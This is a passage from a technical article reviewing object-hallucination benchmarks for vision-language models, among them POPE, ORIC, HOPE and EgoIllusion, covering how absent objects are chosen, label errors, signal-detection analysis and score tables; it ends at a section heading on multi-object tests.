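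Errors among the "present" labels distorted the ranking more. Annotators had labelled parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, which looks like the same mistake the models make. InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" for 93.5% of the objects labelled present, but at most 90.7% of them were there, so some of its hallucinations must have counted as correct answers. After the correction, it dropped from first to tenth of 17 models by average F1. InternVL2.5-78B, which answers "yes" less often, rose from twelfth to second, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first. The ranks changed this much partly because the top eleven models had originally been within 1.3 points of each other.

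### Where the test stands now

Models now get similarly high scores on POPE. Xu and colleagues tested seven open models, which scored between 85.9% and 88.7%. According to *PVFH-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B scores 88.8% and Qwen3-VL-32B, which is four times larger, scores 89.1%. On a harder set of questions with false premises, both score 58.1%.

The difference between the versions has also shrunk. The table compares InstructBLIP's accuracy in 2023 with that of three models from *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) and of Qwen3-VL-2B, which *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested in November 2026.

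| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Fall, random to adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.7% | 81.4% | 74.4% | 14.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1% | 90.7% | 87.8% | 6.4 points |
| InternVL3 | 89.2% | 88.0% | 86.4% | 2.8 points |
| Gemma3n | 88.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% | 2.2 points |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 92.1% | 89.1% | 87.6% | 4.5 points |

These scores cannot rise much further. A perfect observer would lose about 5.5 points to POPE's wrong labels, averaged over the three versions. Another 9% of the questions are ambiguous, and an observer who agreed with the label on half of those would lose 4.5 points more, for a score of about 90%. Ding and Zhang regraded their own system, which combines Qwen3-VL-2B with a larger model, on the *RePOPE* labels. Its accuracy rose from 93.1% to 96.8% on random objects and from 89.0% to 93.7% on adversarial ones, so it was still about 3 points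 less accurate on adversarial objects.

Small differences between models also mean little because the same model's score can vary between papers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B came last of the seven models in Xu and colleagues' comparison, with 85.9%, but averaged 90.9% in *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, which would have put it first. The prompt, the method of extracting the answer or some other detail of the set-up could explain the difference.

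A good score also doesn't show that a model checked for the object itself. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) deleted a random 75% of the visual tokens, and the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE fell by only about 3 points. The remaining tokens may still carry some information about the deleted ones, because the encoder mixes information across patches. For questions about objects that were present, they then blacked out the object's pixels. Qwen3-VL-8B said "yes" to 99% of these questions before the change and 94% after. A black silhouette can reveal what the object was, so they also had an image generator replace the object with something unrelated. Qwen3-VL-8B still reported the original object in 34% of cases, and LLaVA-1.5-7B in 63%.

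One weakness in POPE's design is that half of its questions are about objects that are present, and a co-occurrence prior helps models answer those. POPE's first author, Yifan Li, led a follow-up that removes this advantage, *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The researchers covered one object with a black patch in each of 500 COCO training photographs and asked models whether it was there. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "no" 49% of the time. Qwen2-VL-2B did so 94% of the time, but the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B only 64%.

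POPE has become a poor guide to which model is least likely to report plausible objects that are not there. Mohammad and Younis compared open models on new sets of questions, most of them about objects that the scene suggests. On these questions, the model with the lowest error on POPE did worse than the best available model by an average of 3 to 21 percentage points, depending on the image collection.

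## How ORIC chooses absent objects that fit the picture

POPE's adversarial version chooses absent objects from counts of which objects usually appear together, so a bat leads to the same choices in every photograph. *ORIC*, a test from September 2025 (Li, Ling and colleagues), uses absent objects that suit the particular picture. It also includes questions about objects that are present but out of place, which a model guided by expectation should tend to miss. *ORIC* illustrates both errors with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a photograph of a baseball field, the model correctly ruled out a car but reported a ball that wasn't there. In one of an office, it found the mouse but missed a prominent train.

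### Choosing the objects

To choose absent objects, Li and colleagues start with one COCO photograph, *I*, and look for the most similar one. An image encoder turns each photograph into a list of numbers, *e*, and the distance between two photographs is

$$D(I, I_i) = 1 - \frac{e_I \cdot e_{I_i}}{\|e_I\| \, \|e_{I_i}\|}$$

The photograph at the smallest distance is *I′*. The next step uses CLIP, an image-text model that learned to give a photograph and its caption similar lists of numbers. For each absent object *n*, the researchers take the sentence "an image contains *n*", call it *T*, and measure how well it fits *I′*:

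$$\text{CLIPScore}(I', T) = \frac{f_{I'} \cdot f_{T}}{\|f_{I'}\| \, \|f_{T}\|}$$

Here *f* is CLIP's list of numbers for the image or the sentence. The objects with the highest scores become the questions.

Of the two pictures, the model is then probably shown *I′*, because ORIC's 1,000 photographs come in pairs, one with two questions about present objects and the other with two about absent objects. If so, CLIP scores the objects against the same picture that is used in the question.

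In the paper's kitchen example, the top three absent objects are an oven (0.57), a microwave (0.21) and a spoon (0.16). With two questions per picture, ORIC would ask about the oven and the microwave. (The three scores add up to 0.94, so they are probably shares of a total. Raw CLIPScores elsewhere in the paper average between 0.20 and 0.24. The ranking would be the same either way.)

The present objects come from a different procedure. Li and colleagues rank the labelled objects in a photograph by *A*, the area that their bounding boxes cover, and treat the larger half as background. They give GPT-4o only the names of the background objects and ask whether a smaller object would be there too. An object *o* becomes a candidate if

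$$A_o < \text{median}(A) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{GPT-4o}(o, \text{background}) = \text{"no"}$$

In the kitchen example, the candidates are an apple, a banana and an orange. Fruit is not unusual in a kitchen, so an object labelled "unexpected" can be much less surprising than a train in an office.

Li and colleagues checked 300 questions by hand, 150 of each kind, and found errors in six (2%). Some had wrong labels, and in others the setting did not make the answer surprising. They rated another 125 as only borderline. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. Even 4% would be low compared with the error rate *RePOPE* reports for COCO labels, so the ORIC check was probably more lenient than RePOPE's.

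### A trial with 50 questions

Before building the full test, Li and colleagues took 25 "yes" and 25 "no" questions from POPE, kept the photographs and changed the objects the questions asked about. For a rural scene with a cow, they asked about an absent sheep instead of an absent truck. For a baseball field, they replaced a question about a bat with one about a vehicle that was also in the picture.

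GPT-4o's F1 fell from 100 to 60.8. Three open models, which had scored between 96 and 100, fell to about 58. (ORIC's F1 is the average of one F1 for "yes" and one for "no". On a balanced test it is usually close to accuracy, and guessing would score about 50.)

Fifty questions give only a rough estimate. Treating the F1 as an accuracy of about 60%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.069$$

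The 95% interval is roughly 47% to 74%. Chance can't explain the fall from 100%, but the interval is too wide to rank the four models or to show that GPT-4o did better than guessing. The researchers also picked the new objects themselves and may have favoured hard ones. On the full test, GPT-4o's F1 was 75.5.

### The full test

The full test has 1,000 questions about present objects and 1,000 about absent ones. Li and colleagues asked 18 multimodal models each question in four wordings and averaged the results. The 2026 conference version of *ORIC* replaces GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GPT-5 (the August 2025 release) and Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

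| Model | Unexpected present objects found | Plausible absent objects reported | Separation (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4v-9B | 38.3% | 8.4% | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.3% | 9.0% | 1.40 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 28.7% | 1.40 |
| InternVL3-9B | 71.6% | 17.7% | 1.50 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 93.1% | 45.6% | 1.59 |
| GPT-5 | 70.9% | 13.4% | 1.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.6% | 15.3% | 1.68 |

(For GPT-5, the paper prints 88.6% correct on absent objects, which would mean 11.4% reported. The other figures in the same row imply 13.4%.)

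GPT-4o was right about 71.35% of the absent objects and reported the remaining nearly 29% as present. GLM-4v-9B reported only 8.4% of them, but it also missed more than three-fifths of the objects that were there. A model that tends to answer "no" will make few false reports and many omissions, however well it recognizes objects.

Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose that a model has some amount of evidence for each object and answers "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false reports but increases omissions. If the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for present and absent objects, the distance between the two averages is

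$$d' = z(\text{share of present objects found}) - z(\text{share of absent objects reported})$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. By this measure, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B distinguish present from absent objects equally well, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B just needs more evidence before it says "yes". GLM-4v-9B is both more cautious and worse at the task. If GPT-4o were cautious enough to report only 8.4% of the absent objects, it would still find about 51% of the present ones, compared with GLM-4v-9B's 38%.

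Of the 18 models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered "no" to every question, while Chameleon-7B and Fuyu-8B answered "yes" to more than 99% of them. Li and colleagues partly attribute such errors to the unusual contexts, but on POPE, Llama also answered "no" to every question and Chameleon answered "yes" to almost every one.

Li and colleagues found better evidence that context has an effect by replacing one kind of question at a time with questions about randomly chosen objects.

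| Model | Present objects found, random → unexpected | Absent objects reported, random → plausible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.9% → 79.6% | 14.3% → 28.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.5% → 71.9% | 3.9% → 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.0% → 74.3% | 2.9% → 16.1% |
| InternVL3-9B | 80.9% → 68.8% | 2.2% → 18.3% |
| Emu3 | 67.3% → 48.8% | 2.7% → 18.8% |

Both kinds of error increased, whereas a change of threshold would have reduced one and increased the other. This would be expected if models lean towards what usually belongs in the scene. GPT-5 falsely reported absent objects four times as often when ORIC chose plausible ones.

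### Unexpected objects that models miss

Bayes' rule predicts that a model will miss objects that are present as well as report ones that are absent. Suppose that one office photograph in 1,000 shows a train, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. If the evidence in the picture favours a train by 200 to 1, the posterior odds are still only about 1 to 5, and "no" is the better answer. A large train in plain view should provide far stronger evidence, so a model that misses it is giving the picture too little weight.

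Many of ORIC's objects are not in plain view, though, because the method draws on the smaller half of the objects in each photograph. By ORIC's size bands, 45% of them are small, compared with 28% in POPE. Small objects are harder to find even on POPE, where GPT-4o found 95% of the large objects but only 83% of the small ones.

The published figures for each size band give a rough estimate of how much object size contributed to the fall in recall from POPE to ORIC. If GPT-4o had found small, medium and large objects as often on ORIC as it did on POPE, ORIC's mix of sizes would have lowered its overall recall by about 2 points. It actually fell by about 9. For InternVL3-9B, size accounts for about 3 of the 18 points lost. The bands are broad, so size may explain somewhat more, but most of the fall has another cause.

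*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of error without selecting for small objects. The researchers scored each pair of COCO objects by pointwise mutual information, divided by −log P(*a* and *b*) so that the score runs from −1 for objects that never appear together to 1 for objects that always do. A toaster scores high with a microwave and low with a car. Across five families of vision model, one of them multimodal models, recognition scores for the same kinds of object were between 5.4 and 11.0 points lower when the other objects in the image were atypical. Larger models had a smaller gap, but none closed it.

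The photographs in such a comparison may differ in other ways, such as lighting or clutter. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) reduces this problem by editing objects into natural images. It likewise found that the surroundings helped models identify objects that suited the scene and distracted them from objects that did not.

### Three ways to pick a misleading object

In *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues directly compare ways of choosing absent objects for their test, HOPE (August 2025). They object to POPE's counts because these describe categories and don't reflect what is in the individual picture.

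HOPE ranks the absent objects in three ways. For a present object *p*, an absent object *d* and an image *x*, the scores are

$$h_{\text{co-occurrence}} = P(d \mid p)$$

$$h_{\text{similarity}} = \cos\big(\text{CLIP}(\text{name of } d),\ \text{CLIP}(\text{name of } p)\big)$$

$$h_{\text{content}} = \cos\big(\text{CLIP}(x),\ \text{CLIP}(\text{name of } d)\big)$$

The similarity score is meant to find objects that look alike, but it compares only their names. This assumes that CLIP gives similar numbers to the names of similar-looking things. The content score closely resembles ORIC's CLIPScore.

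Xie and colleagues used 2,000 images from Objects365, a collection with 365 kinds of object. Each image has questions about six present objects and, for each ranking, the six absent objects with the highest scores. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, the share of absent objects that a model reports is recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. Applied to the published results, this gives:

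| Model | Co-occurrence | Similarity | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.7% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12.3% | 17.6% | 22.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 14.0% | 17.0% | 21.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.7% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 17.0% | 23.7% | 30.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 18.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% |

All six models made the fewest errors on objects chosen by co-occurrence, more on objects with similar names, and the most on objects that CLIP matched to the picture. This supports the criticism of category-level counts, at least as a way of finding hard questions.

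This result is weaker evidence that co-occurrence matters less than appearance, because HOPE's co-occurrence score, like POPE's, favours common objects. Pointwise mutual information might have found more misleading ones. The similarity score also has a flaw, because some of the 365 kinds of object it chooses from overlap. For one picture it selected "cosmetics mirror", and a model that answers "yes" because of some other mirror in the picture has not really invented an object.

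ORIC's content score may also select objects that are in the picture but missing from its labels, as POPE's adversarial rule does, because CLIP will tend to rank "oven" highly when the picture shows an unlabelled oven. However, ORIC's hand check of 150 absent objects found only three errors of any kind.

When Xie and colleagues combined HOPE's three rankings, InternVL3-8B's precision dropped from between 77% and 84% to 61%. They infer that the rankings find different weaknesses, but combining them also adds absent objects while the number of present ones stays at six, which by itself lowers precision. With 18 absent objects per image, precision would be about 57% even if the model were no more likely to be wrong about any one of them. HOPE also reports a fall in precision of 9 to 23 points relative to POPE, but that result comes from questions that attach false descriptions to real objects,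 such as a wrong colour or action, so it has no bearing on absent ones.

### Expectation or mistaken identity

The cow and the sheep in the ORIC trial show a problem with both tests. Sheep belong in a rural scene, but they also look somewhat like cows. If CLIP gives "sheep" a high score because it partly mistakes the cow for a sheep, a multimodal model with a similar vision encoder may make the same mistake without any expectation about farms. Li and colleagues treat a high CLIPScore as a sign that an object suits the scene, while Xie and colleagues use almost the same score to find ambiguous things in the picture. The score alone is not enough to determine which interpretation is right.

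A shared encoder can't be the whole explanation, because Emu3 has no separate vision encoder and its false reports still rose from 2.7% to 18.8%. Models may still be mistaking one object for another, since a model can confuse cows with sheep without using CLIP.

Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, an object detector that Li and colleagues also tested, had the largest increase, from 14.5% to 47.0%. A detector reports an object by drawing a box around part of the image, so Grounding DINO probably often mistook one thing for another. But Gairola and colleagues found that detectors also do worse on an object when the objects that usually appear with it are missing, so appearance alone can't explain a detector's errors.

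Xu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) that errors on short yes-or-no questions often begin with poor visual information. On POPE, adding noise to the image, reducing its resolution or using a weaker encoder lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%. A stronger encoder raised it to 86.4%. These results show that the quality of the visual information matters, but they don't rule out expectation as a cause, because expectation has more influence when the picture is blurred.

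Xu and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image most affected the answer. When the model reported an absent object, the influence was concentrated in a smaller part of the image than when it correctly said "no" (the entropy of the map was 6.2% lower). The model may have mistaken something there for the object, or it may equally have been responding to a related object, such as a bat when the question was about a ball.

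*NoLan* provides evidence from POPE's random questions that LLaVA-1.5's encoder could often detect what the whole model got wrong. This finding may not hold for objects that a test selects because CLIP rates them highly.

Errors in the encoder may also come from learned associations. CLIP learned from photographs and captions in which sheep and fields appear together, so it may raise the score for "sheep" because of the field. In the comparison by Gairola and colleagues, OpenCLIP, an open model of the same type, had the largest gap between objects in typical and atypical company, at 11.0 points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's co-occurrence bias may affect their selection and argue that the test should capture this kind of misleading signal. That is a reasonable defence of ORIC as a hard test, but it also means that we can't tell from a high error rate whether the model had an expectation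 at all or, if it did, whether that came from the vision encoder or the language model.

Li and colleagues sorted some of the errors that persisted across all four wordings. For GPT-5, they attributed 25 to the overall scene, 14 to objects that usually appear together and 11 to sets with a missing member. These counts add up to 50, although the paper's text gives 100 cases per model. They had no category for objects that look alike, so mistaken identity could not have appeared in the results.

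Cropping the picture would be a more direct check. Wang and colleagues do this for present objects in DO-Bench, cropping first to the object and its immediate neighbours and then to the object alone. For the absent sheep, a researcher could crop the picture to just the cow. If the model still reported a sheep, the cow's appearance would be the likely cause. If the error disappeared, the field would be the more likely cause, provided the cow stayed the same size. Enlarging the cow would make it easier to recognise, which could also remove the error.

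## How EgoIllusion tests objects that fit an activity but never appeared

POPE and ORIC use still photographs, where the expectation comes mostly from the setting or from neighbouring objects. Video also shows an activity, which suggests particular tools and ingredients. *EGOILLUSION* (Seth, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,400 videos, lasting from 30 seconds to more than five minutes, from cameras that people wore while cooking, cleaning, painting or shopping. Of its 8,000 questions, 2,000 test visual object identification, the paper's term for judging whether a particular object played a part in the activity. In the paper's example, a person cooks with eggs. Carrots would suit the cooking but never appear, so a model should answer that the person did not use any.

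### From a list of events to a pair of questions

The videos came with narrations, which are short sentences such as "C picks a bowl" (C is the person wearing the camera). Five annotators, all graduate students, worked from a list of these events in order and a list of the objects in them. For each video they followed four steps:

1. Infer the activity or the setting.
2. Pick at least two objects from the list.
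3. Replace each one with an object that would fit but is not on the list.
4. Write one question about the original object, with the answer "yes", and one about the replacement, with the answer "no".

In an invented example, a person cracks eggs into a bowl, beats them with a fork and pours them into a pan. The activity is cooking, and the list contains eggs, a bowl, a fork and a pan. An annotator might replace the eggs with carrots and write "Did the person put eggs in the pan?" and "Did the person put carrots in the pan?" Recognising the activity is not enough to answer both correctly, because the two questions describe the same action.

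The list of objects is the test's weak point because narrators don't mention everything. If a narrator wrote only that the person "adds vegetables", an annotator could choose carrots as the replacement even though there were carrots in the pan. POPE has the same problem with missing labels, and in both tests it affects plausible objects most. Reviewers did check 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from across the test, and their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

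### The scores

Three people also took the test. The table gives accuracy on the identification questions. If the correct answer to half of these questions is "yes", as the four steps imply, accuracy determines the gap between how often a model says "yes" to real objects and to replacements. In percentage points, the gap is twice the accuracy, minus 100.

| | Accuracy | Gap in "yes" answers, real minus replacement |
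|---|---|---|
| People | 88.4% | 77 points |
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 48 points |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 69.5% | 39 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.1% | 36 points |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 63.9% | 28 points |
| InternVideo2.5 | 60.8% | 22 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 60.5% | 21 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 58.5% | 17 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 56.8% | 14 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.3% | 13 points |
| ImageBind-LLM | 52.9% | 6 points |
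| Chance | 50% | 0 points |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 41.2% | −18 points |

(Some figures in the paper's text differ from those in its tables. The ones here come from the tables.)

Both models that Seth and colleagues examined, Gemini 1.5 Pro and MiniCPM, gave more wrong "yes" answers than wrong "no" answers. The paper shows this in a bar chart without printed values, but it is enough to set a lower limit on the share of replacements each model accepted. Gemini got 31.9% of the questions wrong. If more than half of those errors were wrong "yes" answers, and half of the questions concern replacements, then Gemini accepted more than 31.9% of the replacements. For MiniCPM the limit is 30.5%.

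The models also leaned toward "yes" on questions about the order of events, such as whether the person opened a gate before or after passing a broom from one hand to the other. Expecting a particular object does not help answer these questions, so at least part of the lean is probably a general tendency to say "yes".

VideoLLaMA2's score is too far below 50% to be bad luck, because the standard error with 2,000 questions is only about 1.1 points. The score implies more "yes" answers for carrots than for eggs, which could be an extreme case of expectation overriding the video. It could also come from the scoring method. The researchers searched each answer's text for a "yes" or a "no", so a model that often gives neither could fall below 50% on any kind of question. Consistent with this, VideoLLaMA2 also scored 38.9% on the order of events and 40.2% on hand actions.

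### Absent or only unused

EgoIllusion's identification questions ask what the person did with an object, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the objects it swaps in are absent from the scene or present but unused. Its definition of the task calls the replacements plausible but absent. It also lists identification under adversarial sampling, which it describes as swapping in something that is in the scene but that the person doesn't handle. If carrots are lying on the counter and a model answers that the person put them in the pan, the model has recognised the carrots correctly but reported an action that didn't happen.

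Models make that reverse inference often. In *Verb Mirage* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues kept the object in each question and changed the verb. If a photograph shows someone holding a cup, the questions might be "Is someone holding a cup?" and "Is someone washing a cup?" Each false verb describes something people do with that object. In one example, a model wrongly reports that someone is kicking a sports ball.

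The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about a third of these questions described an action that was taking place. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered yes to 71% of the other questions, Molmo-7B to 60%, Qwen2-VL-7B to 34% and MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 to 21%. Leaving out the object's name, as in "Is someone eating something?", made little difference for Qwen2-VL-7B, which then wrongly answered yes to 36%.

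Wang and colleagues also tested whether the errors follow learned frequencies, which EgoIllusion does not do. They called an action rare if it made up less than 20% of the labelled actions for its object, meaning a low P(action | object). Models tended to accept common actions that nobody was performing and to reject rare actions that somebody was performing. A co-occurrence prior running from objects to actions would produce this pattern. Incomplete labels could produce some of it too, since a person riding a bicycle is normally also holding and straddling it, and the annotators may have recorded only the riding.

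LLaVA-1.5's high error rate came mostly from a threshold for "yes" that was too low. The model could still tell the actions apart. When the researchers ranked the photographs by the probability it gave to "yes", those that showed the action tended to rank highest. The ranking scored 68.4, compared with 60.5 for a version of CLIP trained on the same collection.

First-person video makes actions somewhat harder to recognise. On scenes filmed by one camera on the actor's head and another across the room, three small open models were about 3 points less accurate with the first-person view. The August 2026 survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* describes a similar weakness in the strongest models built for first-person video. It reports that they recognise what is in front of the camera but not what the hands are doing with it, and that changing a single verb is enough to cause errors.

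*Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of errors in video models, calls this object-action fabrication. In one example, from a test with artificial videos, a model may report that a watermelon broke when somebody shot it, although it stayed whole.

Tong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Perception Collides with Priors*, measured how often models report the expected outcome of such videos instead of the actual one. Each of their 984 generated clips begins and ends normally but has an impossible event in the middle, such as a banana turning into a phone. When asked to choose what happened from four options, Gemini 3 Flash was right 87.7% of the time and Qwen3-VL-Flash 30.6%, although Qwen3-VL-Flash scored 96.7% on normal clips. People scored 100%, but the researchers had kept only clips that people could answer. InternVL3.5 scored 28.8% from the videos and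 99.2% from written descriptions of them, so it could accept impossible events but had difficulty recognizing them in video.

### What the missing comparison leaves open

Unlike POPE, EgoIllusion does not include random objects in its identification questions for comparison. We don't know how often GPT-4o would have said that the person put a stapler in the pan, so we can't tell from its score of 73.9% how much it mattered that carrots fit the activity.

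A side test in the paper nearly fills the gap. Seth and colleagues randomly chose 200 clips and replaced the main object in each question with a random one. A model got credit only if it answered both the original and altered questions correctly. All four models tested, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, did so for fewer than half of the pairs.

That score is easy to misread, because pairs are harder than single questions. Random guessing would get both answers right 25% of the time, and always saying "yes" would never do so. But more than half of the pairs contained at least one mistake, so more than a quarter of all the answers were wrong, even though the replacement objects had no particular connection with the activity. Some of the random objects may have happened to fit, but that is unlikely to explain so many errors.

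The paper attributes these results to a heavy reliance on language priors, but poor visibility could also explain many of them. The researchers deliberately chose scenes in which objects were partly hidden, and the clips are long. Video models usually receive only a sample of frames. With 32 frames from a five-minute clip, the frames are more than nine seconds apart, so a model could miss someone cracking an egg. It would then have only its expectations to go on, and by Bayes' rule it should use them. When the researchers sorted 1,000 wrong answers from all parts of the test, perception errors were the largest category, accounting for 48.6% of Gemini's mistakes and 43.7% of MiniCPM's.

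The wording of a question can also suggest the answer without the video. One example is "Did the person peel the potato with a knife?" Potatoes, peeling and knives often appear together in text, so a language prior alone favors "yes", even without a replacement. Asking the questions without the video measures this bias.

*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with and without the video on 661 other questions about household and first-person videos. The questions were open-ended and could be answered from the video, such as what kind of tool the person is using. The models answered between 83% and 98% correctly with the video and between 24% and 42% without it. Models can therefore answer a fair share of questions from the wording alone, even when they have to produce the answer themselves. EgoIllusion reports no test without the video, so we don't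 know what share of the errors on it comes from the question rather than from the visible activity.

### Questions that take the object for granted

Another 1,000 of EgoIllusion's questions ask why, where or how the person did something, for example "Why did the person push the bicycle?" If there was no bicycle, the model should answer that this didn't happen. When asked how the person collected a nail, which the person had not done, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that the person used a magnet to get a small nail out of a machine's fuel injector.

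Scores are lower on these questions than on identification. GPT-4o falls from 73.9% to 53.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 68.1% to 51.4%. Human scores also fall, from 88.4% to 80.1%, because an open question leaves more ways to be wrong. In one case, the person did drop a water hose, but Gemini got the location wrong. The gap between the two kinds of question therefore reflects more than the effect of presupposing an object.

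The same group built *HALLUCINOGEN*, a test for still images, for that comparison (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2025). It uses 3,000 pairs, each made up of a COCO photograph and an object. Direct questions ask whether the object is in the photograph. Indirect questions ask the model to locate the object, describe its surroundings, or imagine the picture without it.

| Model | Direct | Where it is | What surrounds it | Without it |
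|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 88.2% | 65.5% | 57.3% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 87.3% | 81.3% | 70.4% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.2-VL | 84.6% | 77.6% | 64.6% | 55.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74.5% | 82.2% | 59.5% | 47.3% |

EgoIllusion reports an average of 69.1% for Qwen2-VL on the three indirect kinds of question, down from 87.3%. But the effect depends heavily on the kind of question. LLaVA-1.5 did better when asked where an object was than whether it was there, perhaps because looking for an object's location is a way of checking that it is there.

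On the hardest questions, which asked Qwen2-VL to imagine the picture without the object, 96.2% of its errors treated an absent object as present. Assuming half of the objects were absent, it treated about 94% of the absent ones as present, compared with about 27% when asked where the object was.

Some of this comes from the scoring. A program counted an answer as a denial if it contained a word such as "no" or "not". One of the questions is what purpose the object serves and whether the image could work without it. "No, it could not" is a sensible reply when the object is there, but the program would mark it as a denial. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the answers, and they report that the two methods agreed closely. Another problem is that the questions about removing an object are hypothetical, so a model can accept the premise without treating the object as present in the picture.

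The most useful result for separating causes comes from replacing the photograph with random noise. Noise contains no scene or objects, so it cannot trigger a co-occurrence prior. Yet LLaVA-1.5 denied that the object was present only 69% of the time when asked where it was, 15% when asked about its surroundings and 10% when asked to imagine the picture without it. mPLUG-Owl2's figures were nearly the same. The question alone was enough to make these models describe an object, so HALLUCINOGEN provides little evidence about expectations that come from a scene. Its own illustration also uses an implausible object, a car at a child's dining table.

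*PVFH-Bench* makes a better-controlled comparison, using the same image and the same absent object for both forms of the question. The absent object resembles something in the picture, such as a magazine where the picture shows a newspaper. Averaged over the test's runs, models were right 77.8% of the time when asked whether the look-alike was there and 43.5% when a question presupposed it. When the presupposing questions named a randomly chosen object instead, models were right 72.8% of the time. Presupposition lowers accuracy far more when something in the picture could be mistaken for the object. If the same holds for objects that fit an activity, asking why the person chopped the carrots would be more likely to mislead a model in a cooking video than in a video of someone repairing a bicycle. EgoIllusion could have tested this by putting random objects into its "why" questions.

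Even the simpler identification questions can hint that an object was present. One asks whether the person wiped an oil tank with "the piece of sponge", where "the" implies that there was a sponge. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that the person picked up a piece of sponge and wiped the tank with it.

### People's memory for expected objects

People fill in expected objects too. Brewer and Treyens (1981), in *Role of Schemata in Memory for Places*, had people wait for about 35 seconds in a room arranged as a graduate student's office, then took them elsewhere and asked what had been in it. There were no books, but nine of the 30 people who wrote down their memories listed some. In 1975 work by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, cited in *PVFH-Bench*, people were also more likely to report having seen an absent object after a question that presupposed it. The comparison with multimodal models is limited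 because these people were relying on memory, while a model still has the visual tokens in its context when it answers.

### Newer models

EgoIllusion tested models from 2025 or earlier. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on clips of up to a minute. They added suggestions to some questions, such as "Is it an accordion?" The table shows how often each model accepted an answer that the video contradicted, a plausible answer when the video gave no evidence either way, and an event that the question assumed but the video did not show.

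| Model | Wrong answer, video settles it | Plausible answer, no evidence | Unseen event taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 2.0% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.0% | 11.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.5% | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 29.6% | 70.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 31.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% |

When the video showed whether a suggestion was right, GPT-6.1 Terra accepted 98.5% of correct suggestions and 2.0% of wrong ones, a gap of 96.5 points. GPT-4o's gap on EgoIllusion was 48 points. Not all of that difference is progress, because VideoLLaMA3's gap was also larger on this test, at 67 points compared with 28 on EgoIllusion. This test's shorter clips and different questions evidently made the task much easier. But the best 2026 models were far ahead of VideoLLaMA3 on the same questions, so they would very probably beat the 2025 scores on EgoIllusion too.

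All five models accepted a wrong suggestion more often when the video gave no evidence, as Bayes' rule predicts. The comparison is rough because the questions differed between the two cases. The two strongest models still accepted wrong suggestions at a low rate.

When a question assumed an event that the clip didn't show, such as "After the lamp goes out", GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash treated the event as real more than 40% of the time, about twice as often as Qwen3-VL-8B. Telling the models that they could guess or decline to answer cut Gemini's rate to 13.1% but left GPT-6.1 Terra's at 46.2%. These questions are about events rather than objects, and some of the events could have happened outside the clip. The results still suggest that the best models now handle questions like "Did the person use carrots?" much better than questions like "Why did the person chop the carrots?"

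## What happens with several objects, pictures or clips at once

The tests so far cover one object or action at a time, in one picture or one video of a single activity. If a model has a co-occurrence prior, seeing or naming one thing might also make it report a companion elsewhere. A bat in one picture could lead it to report a ball in the next. Three experiments come close to testing this. ROPE uses several objects in one image, Common-O uses two scenes side by side, and NOAH inserts a clip into another video. NOAH comes closest to isolating the effect of expectation, because it compares absent events that fit the video with absent events that don't. ROPE mostly shows that models repeat their earlier answers, and Common-O makes the task harder without showing why models fail at it.

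### Five marked objects in one picture

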